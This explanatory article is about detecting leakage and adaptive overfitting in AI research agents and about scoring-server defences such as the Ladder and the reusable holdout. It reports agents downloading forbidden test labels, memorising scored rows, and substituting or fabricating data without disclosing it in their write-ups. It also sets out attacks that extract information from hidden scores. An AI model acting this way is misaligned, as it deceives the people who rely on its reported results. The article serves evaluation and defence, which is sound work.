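# Sequestered test data and fresh-task replication for checking AI research agents

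## What a research agent's reported score can hide

A research agent is an AI system that proposes machine-learning methods, writes and runs experiments to test them, and revises its ideas based on the results, with little human help. The AI Scientist, introduced by Sakana AI in 2024, comes up with ideas, runs the code, writes a paper and has another model review it. Kosmos, from 2025, investigates a dataset for twelve hours, and *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) lists several newer systems that automate much of the same cycle. These systems usually return a method and a score, such as the method's accuracy on a benchmark. The score is good evidence for the method only if the agent did not, directly or indirectly, tailor the method to the data used to compute the score.

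### How the loop works

The simplest version of the loop is *autoresearch*, a program that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026. As *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) describes it, the agent gets a program description and an evaluation metric, proposes a change to the code, trains briefly, and keeps the change only if the metric improves. Fortune (2026) reported that some critics thought this was little more than AutoML, the automated tuning of models that Google, Microsoft and others have used for years. However, AutoML systems tend to choose the next trial by random variation or evolutionary search, whereas an agent can read research papers and form a hypothesis about what to change.

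In *ASIA*, Piga and Forgione (2026) used an agent of this kind for system identification, which means learning a model of a physical system from recordings of its inputs and outputs. One of their systems was a pair of water tanks, the upper draining into the lower, and the model had to predict the lower tank's level from the pump's inflow. They gave the agent a plain-English description of the problem and a scoring script that it could run but not edit. It could change the model and the training procedure. In each round, the agent read the record of its earlier trials, formed a hypothesis, edited the code, trained a model and logged the score. It tried 15 configurations. The third reduced the error from 0.681 to 0.430, the fifth reduced it to 0.250, and the last ten did not reduce it further.

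The loop needs its data in separate portions. Each model fits its parameters to the training data. The agent then compares the fitted models on validation data, whose scores it sees and uses to choose between methods. Test data stay out of both steps, so that they can stand in for whatever the method will meet later. Piga and Forgione write θ for a whole configuration (model type, size, training procedure) and cut the training recording into K parts. Each part serves once as validation data while the model trains on the rest, and the configuration's score is the average loss:

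V(θ) = (1/K) × [L₁(θ) + … + L_K(θ)]

Here L_k(θ) is the prediction error on part k, and the agent looks for the configuration θ with the smallest V. V(θ) is a fair estimate of the error on similar new data if θ was chosen in advance, but it is too low if θ was selected by a long search, because θ was then selected partly for suiting those particular K parts.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) restates the textbook rule that a researcher should use the final test set only once. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) bases its definition of success on the same rule, counting a gain on the development data only if it also appears on held-out test data. Piga and Forgione did not fully follow the rule. They logged test scores during the search to monitor progress and forbade the agent to use them, but concede that the scores may have influenced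 its reasoning anyway.

### Three ways for a gain to be empty

Leakage occurs when information about the test data reaches the method by any route. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) asked their agent to predict how mutations alter protein function and told it to stay away from the held-out answers. The agent downloaded held-out test data anyway, and its pipeline used predictions derived from that download. In the same comparison, Kosmos fetched benchmark labels and scores from the internet, so Queen and colleagues had to drop it from the ranking.

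Test data can also leak into training in less obvious ways. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) gives the example of measurements taken close together in time or space. A random split puts near-neighbours in both the training and test sets, so a model can score well by looking up the neighbour. An agent that gathers outside data can also import near-duplicates of test items. *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) applies a filter to catch these.

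An agent can overfit adaptively without opening a forbidden file. Suppose it trains one network from two hundred random starting points and keeps the version that scores best on 1,000 validation images. Part of that version's lead is luck on those images and would disappear on another 1,000. The risk grows when one sample is used for several purposes, as in *MAGNET* (2026), whose loop uses the same evaluation set to analyse errors, select the model and decide when to stop.

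An agent that can see the rows it is scored on can raise its score without relying on luck. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), two coding agents ran an identical unsupervised loop on Quran recitation data, and one reached a very low error partly by memorising the scored rows. Adding one paragraph that told the agents about a held-out split stopped the memorising. Long reuse of a test set does not normally cause overfitting. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* cites studies in which most improvements on heavily used benchmarks carried over to new test sets. How much a score can be inflated depends on how many scores the agent receives and how large the sample is.

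The remaining possibility is that the gain is real but confined to one dataset. Piga and Forgione's agent got its best result on the tanks with a network whose structure favours solutions that die away over time, as draining water does. That advantage should reappear on a new recording of the same tanks, but there is no reason to expect it on a system that keeps oscillating. On their other problem, the flight of a small drone, the agent chose a quite different architecture.

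These failures call for different checks. A fresh sample from the same source exposes most leakage and all adaptive overfitting, because the advantage was limited to particular test items. Leakage between neighbouring measurements is an exception, since another random draw from the same series would leak in the same way. A fresh sample also can't expose a gain confined to one dataset, because that gain is real on every sample from that source. Preventing the agent from reading the test data stops much leakage, but adaptive overfitting remains possible as long as the agent receives scores on that data.

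Different claims need different checks. A score claim is that a method reaches a given result on given data, for example that the tank model's error on the test recording was 0.298, in line with the best published results. A transfer claim is that the gain will reappear under conditions the agent did not optimise for, such as other tanks or other slowly draining systems. A mechanism claim is about why the method works, which a score alone may not show. In the tank experiment's third trial, the agent supposed that the starting network was too small and replaced it with a much larger one, but it changed the training algorithm in the same step. The fall in error from 0.681 to 0.430 therefore can't be attributed to either change alone. To find out whether the larger network caused the gain, someone would have to run an ablation, which means undoing one of the changes and checking whether the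 gain remains.

### A test with a ceiling on honest scores

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (September 2025), Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for several of these faults under controlled conditions. The language models inside the systems might have seen the answers to existing benchmarks during training, so Luo and colleagues invented a task called Symbolic Pattern Reasoning. Each item is a sequence of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule accepts a sequence only if it meets several conditions. For example, the sequence might need exactly three triangles, a red fourth symbol and an even number of squares.

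The dataset for the leakage test, SPR_BENCH, has 20,000 sequences for training, 5,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. Luo and colleagues flipped a random 20% or 30% of the labels, in some runs only in the validation and test portions and in others in all three, and told the systems nothing about it. The flips follow no pattern, so nobody can predict them from the sequences. If a classifier agrees with the true rule on a share a of the items and the noise level is η, its expected measured accuracy is

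a(1 − η) + (1 − a)η

which is highest for a perfect classifier (a = 1), at 1 − η. An honest method therefore tops out at about 80% or 70%. On 10,000 items chance typically moves the figure by less than half a percentage point. A system that reports 90% has either used the flipped test labels or measured something else. As a target to beat, the systems received the ceiling itself, presented as the best published result.

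Each system went through 20 runs. Agent Laboratory exceeded the ceiling in one run, reporting 71% against a limit of 70%. The AI Scientist v2 exceeded it in four, reporting 100% three times and 97.48% once. Luo and colleagues read the code and found no peeking at test data by either system. In the 71% run, Agent Laboratory had scored itself on a subset of the data, where chance affects the score more. In its four impossible runs and one other, the AI Scientist v2 had cut down the dataset or made up a new one, and its final paper did not always disclose this. According to Undark (2026), the write-ups sometimes stated that the analysis had used the original data. In *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, a short talk on the study, Kasirzadeh (2025) said that the systems do peek, but the paper's run-by-run results indicate otherwise.

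The ceiling thus exposed a fault, though not the one it was built to catch. It can also miss the use of test labels when scores are low. Many of Agent Laboratory's runs scored near 50%, no better than guessing, and a system that used test labels to get from 55% to 65% would not have been flagged. The conclusion that there was no peeking therefore rests more on reading the code than on the scores.

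The other finding concerns which experiment a system chooses to report. Both systems have a reward function that rates finished experiments and picks the one to develop further or write up, and in both it has access to test results. Luo and colleagues took 20 research projects on a noise-free version of the task and drew five candidate experiments from each, ranked in the same order by training, validation and test performance. In a second set, they reversed only the test scores, so the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. A reward function that did not use test scores would choose the same candidates from both sets. Each system made 200 choices per set.

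| Candidate's rank on training and validation | Agent Laboratory, true test scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed | The AI Scientist v2, true test scores | The AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

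With the test scores reversed, The AI Scientist v2 chose the candidate with the worst training and validation results about half the time, which it had never done before the reversal. In effect, the test set had become a second validation set, and the system reported a test score that it had also used to choose the candidate. The agents didn't have to break a rule to do this, because the designers had let them see the test results. The experiment does not measure how much this raised the reported accuracies. The reversal created an artificial case in which a candidate does badly in training and very well on the test. Where the two scores rise and fall together, choosing by either one will often pick the same method.

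The same study is relevant to gains confined to one dataset. Luo and colleagues gave the systems 20 benchmarks of graded difficulty, without revealing the grades, and asked them to choose four. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best published score for each benchmark, 47.1% of its choices were in the easiest of five tiers, compared with 18.0% when it could not. Agent Laboratory mostly chose the first four on the list.

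A reader of the finished papers would have had little chance of noticing these faults. When Luo and colleagues asked a language model to spot them from the paper alone, it was right 51% of the time, about the same as random guessing. With the logs and code added, its accuracy rose to 74%, and to 80% for leakage, although the researchers had to plant the leakage cases themselves.

*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) has since repeated part of this experiment on seven newer models, including GPT 5.2, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It reused SPR_BENCH with a 70% ceiling, alongside two similar tasks, and left the labelled test file in the agent's workspace. Human annotators recorded no misuse of the file in these 21 runs, and Yang and colleagues conclude that models have learned well not to misuse test data. But the models still substituted data. When the source data were empty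 or badly incomplete, they finished the task with synthetic data in 36 of 63 runs and failed to disclose it in 13. None of the benchmark's 33 scenarios repeats the selection test, and the models ran in a minimal agent, so neither study covers Kosmos or a newer full research system such as ScientistTwo (2026).

Their conclusion about peeking also seems too generous given the protein case. Luo and colleagues made their task synthetic so that no answers to it would exist online, and Yang and colleagues blocked the usual download commands. Kosmos and DiscoveryAgent both got test data from a public benchmark over the internet, the route that the Luo and Yang experiments closed off.

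Evaluators try to limit an agent's access to the test in several ways. A scoring server returns scores without showing the data. Under separate custody, another party holds the data. In one-time scoring, evaluators freeze a method before its only test. Other checks test the finished method under new conditions of the same task or on new tasks.

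## How repeated scoring gives away hidden data

A scoring server stops an agent from reading the test data, but the agent can still overfit to them by adjusting its submissions in response to its scores, because each score reveals a little about the hidden items. Whether a few hundred scores reveal enough to matter depends on how precise they are, how the agent uses them, and how large the test sample is.

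### The best of a hundred equal models

Suppose an agent trains 100 models, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and a server scores them all on 1,000 hidden items. Chance moves each score away from 80%. The typical size of that movement is the standard error:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0126, or about 1.3 percentage points

Each model's score is right on average, but the agent picks the highest of the 100. If the models' errors are independent, the highest score is on average about 2.5 standard errors, or about 3.2 points, above the true value. Choosing that model doesn't mean passing over a better one, since the other 99 are no better.

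This bias grows slowly with the number of models, from about 1.9 points for the best of ten to 4.1 for the best of a thousand. Enlarging the test reduces it faster, and with 10,000 items the best of 100 models scores only one point too high.

Real models rarely err independently, because networks trained on the same data by similar recipes tend to fail on the same items. Shared luck raises or lowers all their scores together, so it can't put one ahead of another. If ρ is the correlation between two models' errors (0 if independent, 1 if they fail on exactly the same items), the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.9, any two of the models differ on about 3% of the items, compared with 32% under independence, and the bias falls from 3.2 points to 1.0.

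### Combining the scores

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that gets much more out of the scores than picking the highest-scoring submission does, and it needs no machine learning. The hidden labels are zeros and ones. The attacker submits k lists of random guesses, keeps the lists that score above 50%, and builds a final list by taking their majority vote on each item. Each kept list agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these slight advantages.

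With 4,000 hidden labels, the size that Blum and Hardt simulated, a random list of guesses kept for scoring above 50% agrees with about 50.6% of the labels. After 1,000 submissions the attacker has about 500 such lists, and their majority vote should agree with about 61%. The best single list would reach only about 52.6%. Both would score 50% on new items. With k submissions and n hidden items, the inflation grows like √(k/n) for voting and √(ln k / n) for picking the best list. A hundredfold increase in submissions makes the inflation from voting ten times larger but has much less effect on the inflation from picking the best list.

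An analyst can overfit to a holdout set by accident. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated a common procedure on 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records. Each record had 10,000 attributes and a label assigned by coin flip, so no classifier could be expected to beat 50% on new data. The analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, combined the 500 strongest into a classifier, and tested it on the same holdout, where it scored over 63%. The score was inflated because the analyst had already used the holdout to choose the attributes.

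### Counting the possible replies

A general limit on this damage comes from counting. Imagine writing down, before anyone draws the hidden data, every model that the agent could end up with. If the list has M entries, then with probability at least 1 − δ the measured error of every model on it lies within

√( ln(2M/δ) / (2n) )

of that model's true error. Here n is the number of hidden items, drawn independently from one source, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails, often 0.05. The symbol ln stands for the natural logarithm, and the error on each item has to lie between 0 and 1.

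Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, implies that for one model fixed in advance, the chance of a deviation larger than ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). The chance that at least one of M models deviates that far is at most M times this limit, or 2M·exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound. For 100 models, 1,000 items and δ = 0.05, the bound is 6.4 points. That is twice the average bias worked out above, because the guarantee has to hold in 95% of cases and for models of any accuracy.

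Dwork and colleagues extend the argument to adaptive agents, which build later models in response to earlier scores, by letting M be the number of possible reply sequences instead of the number of models. This works because the agent's choices depend on the hidden data only through the server's replies, so each possible sequence of replies leads to one model, which someone could in principle have written down beforehand. Since b bits can encode 2^b sequences, the margin depends on how many bits it takes to describe what the agent saw, which is why researchers call it a description-length bound.

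By this measure, precise scores give away a lot of information. An accuracy on 1,000 items can take 1,001 values, or about ten bits. After 50 such scores, the guaranteed margin is 42 points, which is too wide to be useful. If the server had answered only "better" or "not better", the margin after 50 replies would be 14 points. These are worst cases, and an agent that ignored most of what it received would do far less damage. Still, the calculation suggests a remedy, which is to put less information in each reply.

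### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competition leaderboards. The server keeps one number, the best error so far, and a step size η chosen beforehand. For each submission it does the following:

1. It computes the submission's error on the hidden data.
2. If that error is lower than the best so far by more than η, it rounds the new error to the nearest multiple of η, stores it as the new best and returns it.
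3. Otherwise it returns the old best again.

With a step of one percentage point and a best error of 20%, a submission at 19.6% gets the reply "20%", as would one at 35%, while a submission at 18.7% gets "19%". The attacker who submits random guesses therefore learns almost nothing from most submissions. Each new best also makes the next one harder to reach by luck, so the number of informative replies grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions.

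The guarantee comes from counting the possible sequences of replies. An error that starts at or below 100% can fall by a full step η at most about 1/η times, so a complete record of the replies needs only the times when the best changed and the new values. A smaller step makes the published figure finer but allows more changes. Blum and Hardt balance the two and get an error of order (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3) after k submissions. They also prove that no method can do better than order √(ln k / n), even if the entrant fixes all the models in advance. Leaving the logarithm aside, halving the guaranteed error takes eight times as many items with a cube root, compared with four times as many with a square root.

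The Ladder guarantees only that the published best score is close to the true error of the best model so far, not that every submission gets an accurate score. This restriction is deliberate. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can accurately answer many more than n² adaptively chosen questions, and the Ladder avoids this limit by leaving most of them unanswered.

Choosing η in advance is awkward, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that doesn't need it. The server compares the new submission with the previous best on each test item and requires an improvement of at least one standard error of the difference. They describe this use of a significance test as heuristic. When they reran 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality competition on Kaggle, the Ladder reproduced the published ranking almost exactly. That competition had shown little overfitting, so the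 rerun shows only that the Ladder does little harm to an honest contest. The evidence that it protects against overfitting comes from the simulated attack.

The guarantee also assumes one account per entrant. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of items needed for a given error grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant has. A developer who runs twenty agents in parallel and pools their results is like an entrant with twenty accounts.

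### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues protect a holdout set in another way, with an algorithm called Thresholdout. The analyst can do anything with the training data but can reach the holdout only by submitting a question, such as "how accurate is this model?" The algorithm starts with a threshold T and a budget B, and it handles each question as follows:

1. It computes the answer on the training data and on the holdout.
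2. If the two differ by less than T, with some random noise added to the threshold, it returns the training answer. The analyst learns only that the holdout roughly agrees.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout answer with noise added and reduces B by one.
4. When B reaches zero, it stops answering.

Suppose T is 4 points and a model scores 85% in training. If it scores 83% on the holdout, the reply is 85%. If it scores 76%, the reply is a number near 76%, and the analyst has used up one unit of budget. The noise makes the replies differentially private, meaning that changing any single holdout record would barely change the probability of any reply. Because the analyst can't detect individual records, they can't fit a model to those records' quirks.

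The number of questions can grow exponentially with the holdout size n, as long as fewer than roughly n² of them reveal overfitting. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) identifies this limit as the method's weakness. In the coin-flip experiment, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting, and its reported accuracy stayed within the 4-point tolerance of the true accuracy. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the attributes informative, the analyst still found a good classifier. They ran both experiments with smaller parameters than their proof requires, so the results support the method but do not test the guarantee.

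The basic version would work poorly with modern networks, which often fit their training data almost perfectly and do several points worse on anything else. Even an honestly trained model could use up budget with every question. Dwork and colleagues note that the comparison figure need not come from the training data. A research agent could instead supply its score on its own validation data, and the budget would then fall only when that score diverged from the hidden one.

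Their other algorithm, SparseValidate, adds no noise. It answers yes-or-no questions about the holdout, such as whether a model fails a check, and limits how many times the answer can be yes. If most answers are no, few reply sequences are possible, and the counting bound stays small.

### A ladder that returns one bit

Bertran, Roth and Wu combine the two ideas in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (June 2026). Roth also helped design the reusable holdout. Their server compares each submission with the best so far and returns one bit, improved or not improved. It stops after a fixed number of submissions or a fixed number of improvements, whichever comes first.

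With 50 submissions and at most 7 improvements, the possible histories are few enough to count. The first submission always counts as an improvement. The second improvement can then fall on any of the other 49 submissions, the second and third together on any pair of them, and so on. Bertran and colleagues split the 5% chance of failure equally over the seven improvements. For 5,000 validation items, their formula gives these margins:

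| Improvement | Possible reply sequences | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2.4 |
| 2nd | 49 | 3.1 |
| 3rd | 1,176 | 3.6 |
| 5th | 211,876 | 4.2 |
| 7th | 13,983,816 | 4.7 |

Seven improvements chosen adaptively from 50 attempts only double the uncertainty of a single untouched measurement. The margins are still wide compared with the gains that machine-learning papers usually report. To show that the seventh model is truly better than the first, the agent would need to gain about seven points. A sharper inequality for accuracies far from 50% cuts the last margin to about 2.5 points for a model at 94%. Whoever runs the server must fix both limits before the search starts, because choosing them afterwards to suit the outcome invalidates the count.

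### How much inflation no rule can prevent

*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) proves that these bounds are about right for some agents, with a construction that uses only one-bit comparisons.

Suppose a hidden pool has 48 items, drawn from a source in which 12 kinds of item are equally common. The expected number of each kind is four, but by chance the pool holds more of some than of others. Suppose also that a program can recognise an item's kind and perform better on one kind by performing worse on another. The attacker submits a program that favours kind 1 over kind 2 and asks whether it beats a neutral program. From the reply, the attacker learns which of the two kinds is more common in the pool. Six such comparisons cover all 12 kinds in pairs, and the final program favours the more common kind in each pair. Its true score equals the neutral program's, because the kinds are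 equally common in the source, but its measured score is higher. If the program can shift its score on an item by half the scoring range, the proof guarantees an average inflation of about 3 points out of 100. Gallego's simulation gave about 14.

In general, k such comparisons on n items inflate the score by an amount of order √(k/n). The counting bound for k bits has the same order, so no guarantee that covers every agent can be tighter by more than a constant factor. In Gallego's construction, each comparison is against a fixed program and could go either way, so each reply carries a full bit. The Ladder's figures are better because it compares each score with the best so far, which keeps rising, so most replies are "no" and carry less information.

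The proof assumes that programs can tell the kinds apart. Gallego shows that an attacker who can only name individual values achieves almost nothing when each value is rare, as with problem sizes drawn from a very wide range. Grouping the values into broad bands restores most of the effect, and in simulation it made the attack more than forty times as strong. The assumption is realistic for code. Gallego found that language models optimising graphics-processor programs wrote branches for specific values unprompted.

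### Why old benchmarks held up

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether about a decade of tuning image classifiers against the same public test images had inflated their scores, as this reasoning predicts. They built new test sets for CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes), following the original procedures as closely as they could. They then ran existing models on 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

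Every model's accuracy fell, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%. With 10,000 images, chance accounts for about one point at most. Recht and colleagues split the remaining drop into an adaptivity gap, which arises when models fit the old test images, and a distribution gap, which arises when the new images are harder on average. Separating the two requires a range of models, because one model's drop could come from either. If adaptive overfitting were the cause, later models, which had gone through more tuning, should have lost more.

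Models that scored higher on the old test sets lost less accuracy on the new ones. Each point gained on the old ImageNet test set corresponded to 1.11 points on the new one, and each point gained on CIFAR-10 corresponded to 1.69. The ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues also showed that small choices in building a test set can easily alter its difficulty. They built three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs, varying only how often crowd workers had to agree that a photograph showed its class. Average accuracy on the three versions differed from accuracy on the original test by −11.8, −3.2 and +2.1 points.

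The experiment can't rule out that tuning on the test set led to overfitting that inflated every model's score by about the same amount, because the slopes would look the same either way. Ruling this out requires a second test set drawn at random from the same pool as the first. Kaggle competitions provide one, because the platform splits the hidden data at random, shows scores on one part during the contest and uses the other for the final ranking.

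Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. They looked most closely at the 34 that used plain accuracy. In 33 of these, the two scores rose together almost one for one, and the organisers of the other competition confirmed that its split was not properly random. When only the top tenth of submissions were considered, two more competitions stood out. One had a public test set of 90 items. The other had about 4,000 items, but they came from only seven people, so its effective size was much smaller.

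There was some overfitting. Large gaps between public and private scores occurred more often than chance would predict, especially among the best submissions. In an insurance competition with 24,532 entries, the top submissions scored about one point higher on the public part than on the private part. With almost 60,000 public items, the standard error of a public score is only about 0.2 points, so luck on a single score doesn't explain the gap. But one point is small, and the effect was smaller in most competitions.

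Several things could explain these numbers. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers unknowingly behave like the Ladder, acting on a score only when it clearly beats the previous best and so ignoring most of the information they receive. Similarity between models would also help, because correlation shrinks the best-of-many bias. Blum and Hardt found that the top 50 entries in the photo competition failed on much the same items, and Recht and colleagues saw many shared errors among networks on CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues conclude that their data favour neither explanation. Many benchmarks were also large. None of these protections is certain to hold for an agent, which can run hundreds of trials without a break and respond to differences that a person would dismiss as noise.

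### Testing the explanation on agents

Bertran and colleagues propose a further explanation, that successful methods can be described briefly. A researcher may have looked at thousands of scores, but the resulting method consists of a familiar architecture, an optimiser and a handful of settings. If a few words are enough to describe the method, it can contain little information about the test set. Researchers can test this explanation with agents because an agent, unlike a person, can start again with no memory of earlier results.

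The experiment used three roles, all played by Claude Opus. An explorer tried to improve a model for up to several hundred rounds and saw a validation score each time, but never the validation examples. A compressor read the explorer's records and condensed the method into a prompt of at most 64 or 32 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A fresh reproducer received only that prompt, the training data and some starter code. The eight tasks were predicting income from census data, classifying synthetic gene-expression records, judging the sentiment of film reviews, classifying images from CIFAR-10 and from ImageNet, generating images, modelling language, and predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. For each task, Bertran and colleagues also held back another set of data, called the holdout, and no agent saw any scores on it.

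The explorers set 41 new validation records. For 38 of these, the reproducer came within 5% of the explorer's validation result or beat it, whether the prompt was limited to 64 tokens or 32. Two of the failures were on ImageNet and one was on CIFAR-10. Reproducers with an empty prompt only about matched the explorer's first attempt, so the improvement depended on information in the prompts. On the language task, 16 tokens were enough, but performance collapsed at 8 because settings such as the batch size no longer fit in the prompt. Validation and holdout results stayed close on all eight tasks.

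With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, even a 32-token prompt could take so many forms that the bound's guaranteed margin on 5,000 items is about 20 points. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose, since real prompts come from a much smaller set of sensible recipes. The bound also covers only the reproducer's model, not the explorer's, so the main evidence that the explorers had not overfitted is the agreement with the holdout.

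The one-bit experiment gives firmer results. On all eight tasks, with three runs per condition, explorers that received only "improved" or "not improved" matched or slightly outperformed explorers with full scores on the holdout. On the five classification tasks, the sharper version of the guarantee gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points, and the observed gaps between validation and holdout were 0.0 to 1.9 points. Since full scores gave these agents no visible advantage, evaluators have good reason not to provide them.

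### What happens when the agent tries to cheat

Bertran and colleagues also tried to cause overfitting on purpose. They told explorers to maximise validation performance "at all costs" and gave them the labelled validation examples. On several tasks they cut the validation set (from 5,000 images to 200 for CIFAR-10), and on two they added wrong labels that an agent could memorise to raise its score. The validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Reproducers with 128-token prompts fell more than 5% short of the explorer at all 38 of these checkpoints and at 6 of the other 64. Failure to reproduce the explorer's result therefore detected overfitting with 100% sensitivity and 91% specificity.

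These rates come from an easy case. The explorers trained on the validation examples instead of overfitting through scores. A reproducer without those examples could hardly repeat the gain, particularly as it was instructed to ignore any mention of validation data. The experiment shows that the check catches gross leakage, but it is much less able to catch small gains. When the explorer's model is 94% accurate, a reproducer can fall 4.4 points short and still pass. The 3.2-point bias from choosing the best of 100 models would fall within that tolerance.

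Even a short prompt can carry a lucky result. An agent that trains one network from 200 random starting points can identify the best-scoring one in under eight bits. A reproducer that follows the recipe closely enough could then repeat the lucky score on the same validation images and appear to confirm it. The counting bound allows for this with a margin of 6.7 points for 200 candidates and 1,000 items. A short description therefore limits how much a method can have overfitted, but that limit may be larger than the claimed gain.

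The study did not test the case that matters most for a scoring server, which is an agent told to raise a hidden score by any means and given only the scores. Explorers that received only scores had neutral instructions to try a range of approaches and choose among them by the metric, while those with aggressive instructions also had the data. An agent in the untested case could try Blum and Hardt's vote or Gallego's comparisons, neither of which resembles an ordinary training recipe. The finding that agents overfit little, like most of the record from ImageNet and Kaggle, is about attempts to find better ways to train a model. There is little reason to extend it to agents that look for weaknesses in the scoring.

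The one-bit guarantee extends to AI research agents because it depends on the number of replies and assumes nothing about strategy. It requires the replies to be the agent's only source of information about the hidden items, so parallel runs that share results have to count as one run. A language model that saw the validation data during training has another source. Bertran and colleagues concede that their results don't fully exclude this, and they suggest using datasets collected after the model's training ended. The guarantee also doesn't help if the scoring rule itself is flawed. A method that exploits a flaw present in every sample from the source has a high true score under that rule, so it will also score well on the hidden data.

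## Scoring servers and private leaderboards

The agent sends a submission to a scoring server, which scores it against the hidden labels and returns a reply either immediately or after the search has ended. Designs differ at each step, and these differences determine which false gains the server can prevent.

### What the agent sends and what comes back

A file of predictions takes the least work to score. The agent gets the test inputs without their labels and uploads an answer for each one. The server compares these answers with the labels, but it can't determine whether they came from a trained model or, for example, from a language model that might have recalled them from its training data.

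If the agent uploads trained weights, the server can run the model on inputs the agent has never seen, so the agent can't prepare answers to specific items. A lucky random starting point still helps the score, because its effect is already in the weights. If the agent uploads the complete training code, the server can retrain the model from a new starting point to test the training method, but each submission then requires a full training run.

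A scoring server can reply to a submission with an exact score, a rounded score, a single bit, or a message that the file is valid, or it can send nothing. An agent can use a score to choose its next step only if the score arrives before the search ends.

Kaggle combines immediate and delayed scores. Entrants upload predictions for all the hidden items without knowing which items count towards the public leaderboard and which towards the private one. The public leaderboard is shown during the contest, and the private one decides the final ranking. Competitions often allow up to five submissions a day, so an entrant could collect about 450 public scores in three months. Overfitting to those scores doesn't help in the final ranking, because entrants don't see any private scores during the contest.

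### How MLE-bench rebuilds hidden test sets

In *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) turned 75 past Kaggle competitions into a test for AI agents. They started from 5,673 completed competitions, excluded those run by the community and screened the remaining 586 by hand. Kaggle often keeps the test labels secret after a competition ends, so the researchers then made a new hidden test set from the published training data, usually by setting aside 10% of it. They checked that the organisers' sample submission scored about the same on the new test set as on the old one.

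MLE-bench compares agents with people by placing each agent's score on a saved copy of a Kaggle contest's private leaderboard. It uses the private leaderboard because submissions sometimes overfit to the public one. Scores that meet Kaggle's thresholds earn a bronze, silver or gold medal. In a contest with at least 1,000 teams, bronze requires a place in the top 10%. The main result is the percentage of attempts that earn any medal.

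An agent has 24 hours to produce a file of predictions. It can use a local server to check whether the file is valid as often as it likes, but the server never returns a score, so the agent can't use the replies to overfit to the test set.

The labels are kept out of the workspace, but they come from files that anyone could once download, so a model may have been trained on them. In an early trial, GPT-4's base model could continue the data file from Kaggle's Titanic competition from its first few rows. The rules therefore forbid agents to fill in predictions from their own knowledge, and a language model checks the logs for violations. A plagiarism detector also compares each agent's code with 50 public notebooks from the same competition.

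Chan and colleagues tested for subtler effects of memory by rewriting all 75 task descriptions to make the competitions hard to recognise. GPT-4o won medals in 8.4% of attempts with the rewritten descriptions and 8.5% with the originals. Recognising the competition evidently gave GPT-4o little advantage, but the result doesn't extend to later models, which may have seen more of Kaggle in training.

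Without test scores, an agent has to set aside its own validation data and use it to choose a final submission. Chan and colleagues saw early signs that agents did this badly. When they gave GPT-4o 100 hours per competition and graded its current best attempt every hour, the number of medals sometimes fell because AIDE, the search program around the model, had replaced a solution with one that looked better but was worse.

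### Measuring the selection gap

In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) measured how much these mistakes lowered scores on 22 of the simpler MLE-bench competitions. Their agents build a collection of candidate programs by repeatedly improving earlier ones. Each program estimates its own performance by five-fold cross-validation on the training data, and the agent submits the program with the best estimate.

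The agent uses validation scores both to choose which candidate to improve next and to choose its final submission. Toledo and colleagues replaced them with test scores for one or both of these choices. Using test scores only to choose the final submission raised the medal rate from a baseline of about 40% to 47% by 9 to 13 percentage points according to their summary, and by 9 to 11.6 in their detailed results. This means the agents had often produced a medal-winning program but submitted one that didn't win a medal.

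For some agents, using test scores throughout the search added little beyond using them only for the final choice. An agent using Monte Carlo tree search, which regularly returns to less-explored candidates, gained 9.4 points in total, and one that evolved a population of programs gained 12.4. Both got the whole gain when test scores were used only for the final choice. Two greedy agents, which always build on the best candidate so far, gained 15 and 16.6 points, and the final choice accounted for more than 60% of that.

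These figures overstate what better validation could recover. Choosing by test score and then reporting the same score introduces best-of-many bias, so the measured gap includes luck on the test set as well as the true loss from choosing badly. It would be cleaner to choose on one half of the test data and score on the other.

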